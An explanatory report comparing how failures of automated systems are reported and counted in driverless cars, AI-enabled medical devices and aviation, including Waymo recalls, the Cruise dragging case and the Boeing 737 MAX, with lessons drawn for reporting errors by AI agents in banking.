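Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, publishes its mileage voluntarily. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 per million miles on comparable streets. Waymo's rate is 82% lower, which works out to about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. The human figure includes an upward adjustment for injury crashes not reported to the police. Without it, the reduction would be about 74%.

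The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and reports an injury crash rate 81% lower than that of human drivers, and a rate 68% lower for all crashes serious enough to report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) noted that the researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. The public can see both failures and exposure for Waymo only because it chose to publish its mileage. A company with a worse record would have less reason to do so. According to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026), IIHS considers the federal monitoring system inadequate for a large expansion of driverless cars.

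Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, where its cars had problems in the autumn. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic, and a driver's video of it spread online. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November but didn't announce the ban until 17 November. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere.

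That week Waymo also filed two recalls, described in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerned police hand signals and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who then disappeared behind an obstruction. Waymo had finished the software update for that fault on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had no final remedy by the end of the month. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that each recall seemed to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The recall documents listed 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury.

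The federal crash order would not have revealed those 11 incidents, because the cars didn't hit anything. They became public because American law requires manufacturers to report safety defects even when no one has been hurt, and because other drivers have cameras. A bank whose agent made the same kind of harmless error 11 times would have no similar duty to tell the public.

However, publicity did not fix the problem. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that in June Waymo had already recalled its cars for driving past ramp closures into construction sites. Both Waymo and the public had five months' warning of these failures. NHTSA is also investigating whether a software update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after the update.

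An older case shows how useful a recall can be to other companies. In October 2021, a test car belonging to the developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. Small rounding differences had caused the software to register, wrongly, that the car was out of position. The recall covered only three vehicles, yet NHTSA had published the cause by March 2022. AXA Rosenberg's mix-up of decimals and percentages was a comparably simple error, but the public waited almost four years for an explanation. Much of that difference must be because a car hitting a sign is far easier to notice than a badly balanced portfolio.

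### Stalled cars and a missing piece of video

Driverless cars sometimes stop in a traffic lane and can't continue until a person moves them. Companies in California didn't have to report these stops, and the DMV learned of them only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). San Francisco's transport officials warned in 2023 that the reported cases were probably a fraction of the total, because most reported stops happened late at night, when few people are around to notice. So a regulator could be unable to count a common failure on public streets, even at a company it regulated closely.

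California changed its rules in April 2026. Companies must now report these stoppages, system failures and total miles, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For each stoppage, they must report how many minutes the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The rules also keep crash reporting mandatory in the state if the federal order lapses.

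Even a clear duty to report works only if companies report honestly. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permits after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

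The omission did not last long. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended the permits about three weeks after the crash. Emergency crews had attended, the pedestrian had survived, and several public bodies were asking questions. A bank examiner has fewer independent sources. If a bank reported a loan-servicing failure but left out the agent's role, the best evidence of the omission would be in the bank's own logs.

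### Medical devices, where the reports are public but the cause is unclear

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report, normally within 30 days, any death or serious injury that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody but would probably cause serious harm if it happened again, so the rule captures some near misses. The FDA publishes most of these reports, without patients' names, in a searchable database.

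Suppose a program that marks possible tumours on scans misses one. The radiologist misses it too, and the patient learns of the cancer a year later. The hospital may record a late diagnosis without suspecting the software. If someone does file a report, they may name the scanner but not the algorithm, because the form has no dedicated field for AI. In a 2024 paper in npj Digital Medicine, Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports filed with the FDA about devices that use AI. About 25% described a problem that the AI might have contributed to, and another 35% had too little information to tell.

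Even a large rise in reports can be hard to interpret. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and injuries involving TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, since its maker added AI in 2021, compared with eight in the three years before. The company replied that such reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. Surgeons may also have been using it much more often, but the FDA doesn't publish how many operations involve each device.

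Recalls are a more reliable record, because a manufacturer has to accept that something is wrong. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Dai and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. That figure probably overstates how early recalls happen, since many of the devices were too new to have had a late one.

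Most of the recalled devices had reached the market without clinical validation, which tests a device on patients or patient data. The share without validation was about 40% at private companies, 78% at large listed companies and 97% at smaller listed ones. Listed companies made roughly half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Weak testing could explain part of this difference. Listed companies may also sell more units, which makes faults more likely to appear and be noticed.

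Nobody outside a supervisory agency could do a similar study of banks. Lee and colleagues needed public lists of authorised products and recalls, and the financial sector publishes neither for its models or agents.

### Aviation's near misses

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later, a TWA crew who had not received United's warning made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

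The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened, and NASA removes the names before it shares the report. If the FAA learns of the event some other way, it generally won't fine or suspend someone who reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

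These reports are useful for showing how an error nearly happened, for example through a confusing instruction or an autopilot that did something the crew didn't expect, but they can't show how often it happens. Reporting is voluntary, and a well-publicised problem attracts more reports. An airline whose pilots trust the reporting system may also look more dangerous than one whose pilots don't report problems. Dividing reports by flight hours, which are public, would therefore give a misleading rate, and rates calculated from reports of drug side effects are misleading for the same reason. NASA tells users to treat a count of reports only as a minimum for the number of events.

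Banks have plenty of comparable material in the actions that AI agents proposed and reviewers refused. A neutral body could collect accounts of what the agents tried to do and publish them without naming any bank. Forecasters would learn about new kinds of failure early, although they still couldn't estimate a failure rate.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017 with MCAS, a program that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

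Aviation has some of the most demanding approval rules of any industry, but the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that Boeing had not told the FAA about this. Airline pilots couldn't have named MCAS in a near-miss report, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

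On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia experienced the fault and landed safely, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Their entry in the maintenance log omitted some of the most important symptoms. The airline flew the same aircraft the next morning, and it crashed, killing 189 people. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might have up to 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the public didn't see the estimate for a year. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

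People found out about the failure in much the same order as at Citigroup. The company had evidence first, the regulator had a serious warning before the worst was over, and the public found out from the damage. But the explanation came far faster than it usually does in finance, since Indonesian investigators published a preliminary report within a month of the first crash.

Even 200,000 flights without a crash could not have shown that the MAX was safe. By the 3/n rule, that record is compatible with a rate of up to 15 crashes per million flights, many times the normal rate for a modern airliner.

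### What seems to make a sector lead

The table compares the American rules for the other three sectors with finance.

| | Driverless cars | Medical devices | Aviation | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the trigger name the automated system? | Yes, if it was on within 30 seconds of a crash | No, only harm or malfunction involving a device | No, mostly accidents and serious incidents | No, for incident reports |
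| Are reports public? | Yes, monthly, with some fields withheld | Yes, mostly | Yes, without names for near misses | Rarely, apart from enforcement orders |
| Is exposure published? | By Waymo voluntarily; California now collects miles | No | Yes, as flights and hours | No, for agents |
| Are near misses collected? | Some, through recalls and California's new rules | Some malfunctions | Yes, with protection for reporters | Only in firms' own records |

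All four sectors are heavily regulated, so regulation in general doesn't seem to be what matters. Driverless cars have the most promising reporting rules, because use of the automated system triggers a report that the public can read. Medicine also has public reports, but use of AI doesn't trigger them, and analysts often can't tell whether AI was involved. Aviation has the best collection of near-miss reports, but these didn't expose a program that the people filing them had never heard of.

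A financial version of the trigger could apply whenever an agent had acted on the affected account or system shortly before an error above a certain size. The bank in the earlier example would then have to mention the agent in its first report, before its engineers had agreed on a cause. The supervisor could count such cases, and the public could too if the supervisor published them.

This inference rests on four sectors that differ in much more than their reporting rules. Bystanders can film a car that fails on a public street, but they cannot see a bank's agent fail inside a database. With so few cases, that difference in visibility could explain the result just as well as the trigger does. Changes within a sector are better evidence, because the streets were just as public before the rules changed. NHTSA says its crash information was poor before its 2021 rule, and until 2026 California's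 regulator relied on social media to learn of stalled cars. But NHTSA is assessing its own rule, and California's new reports are too recent to show how many stalled cars the public had missed.
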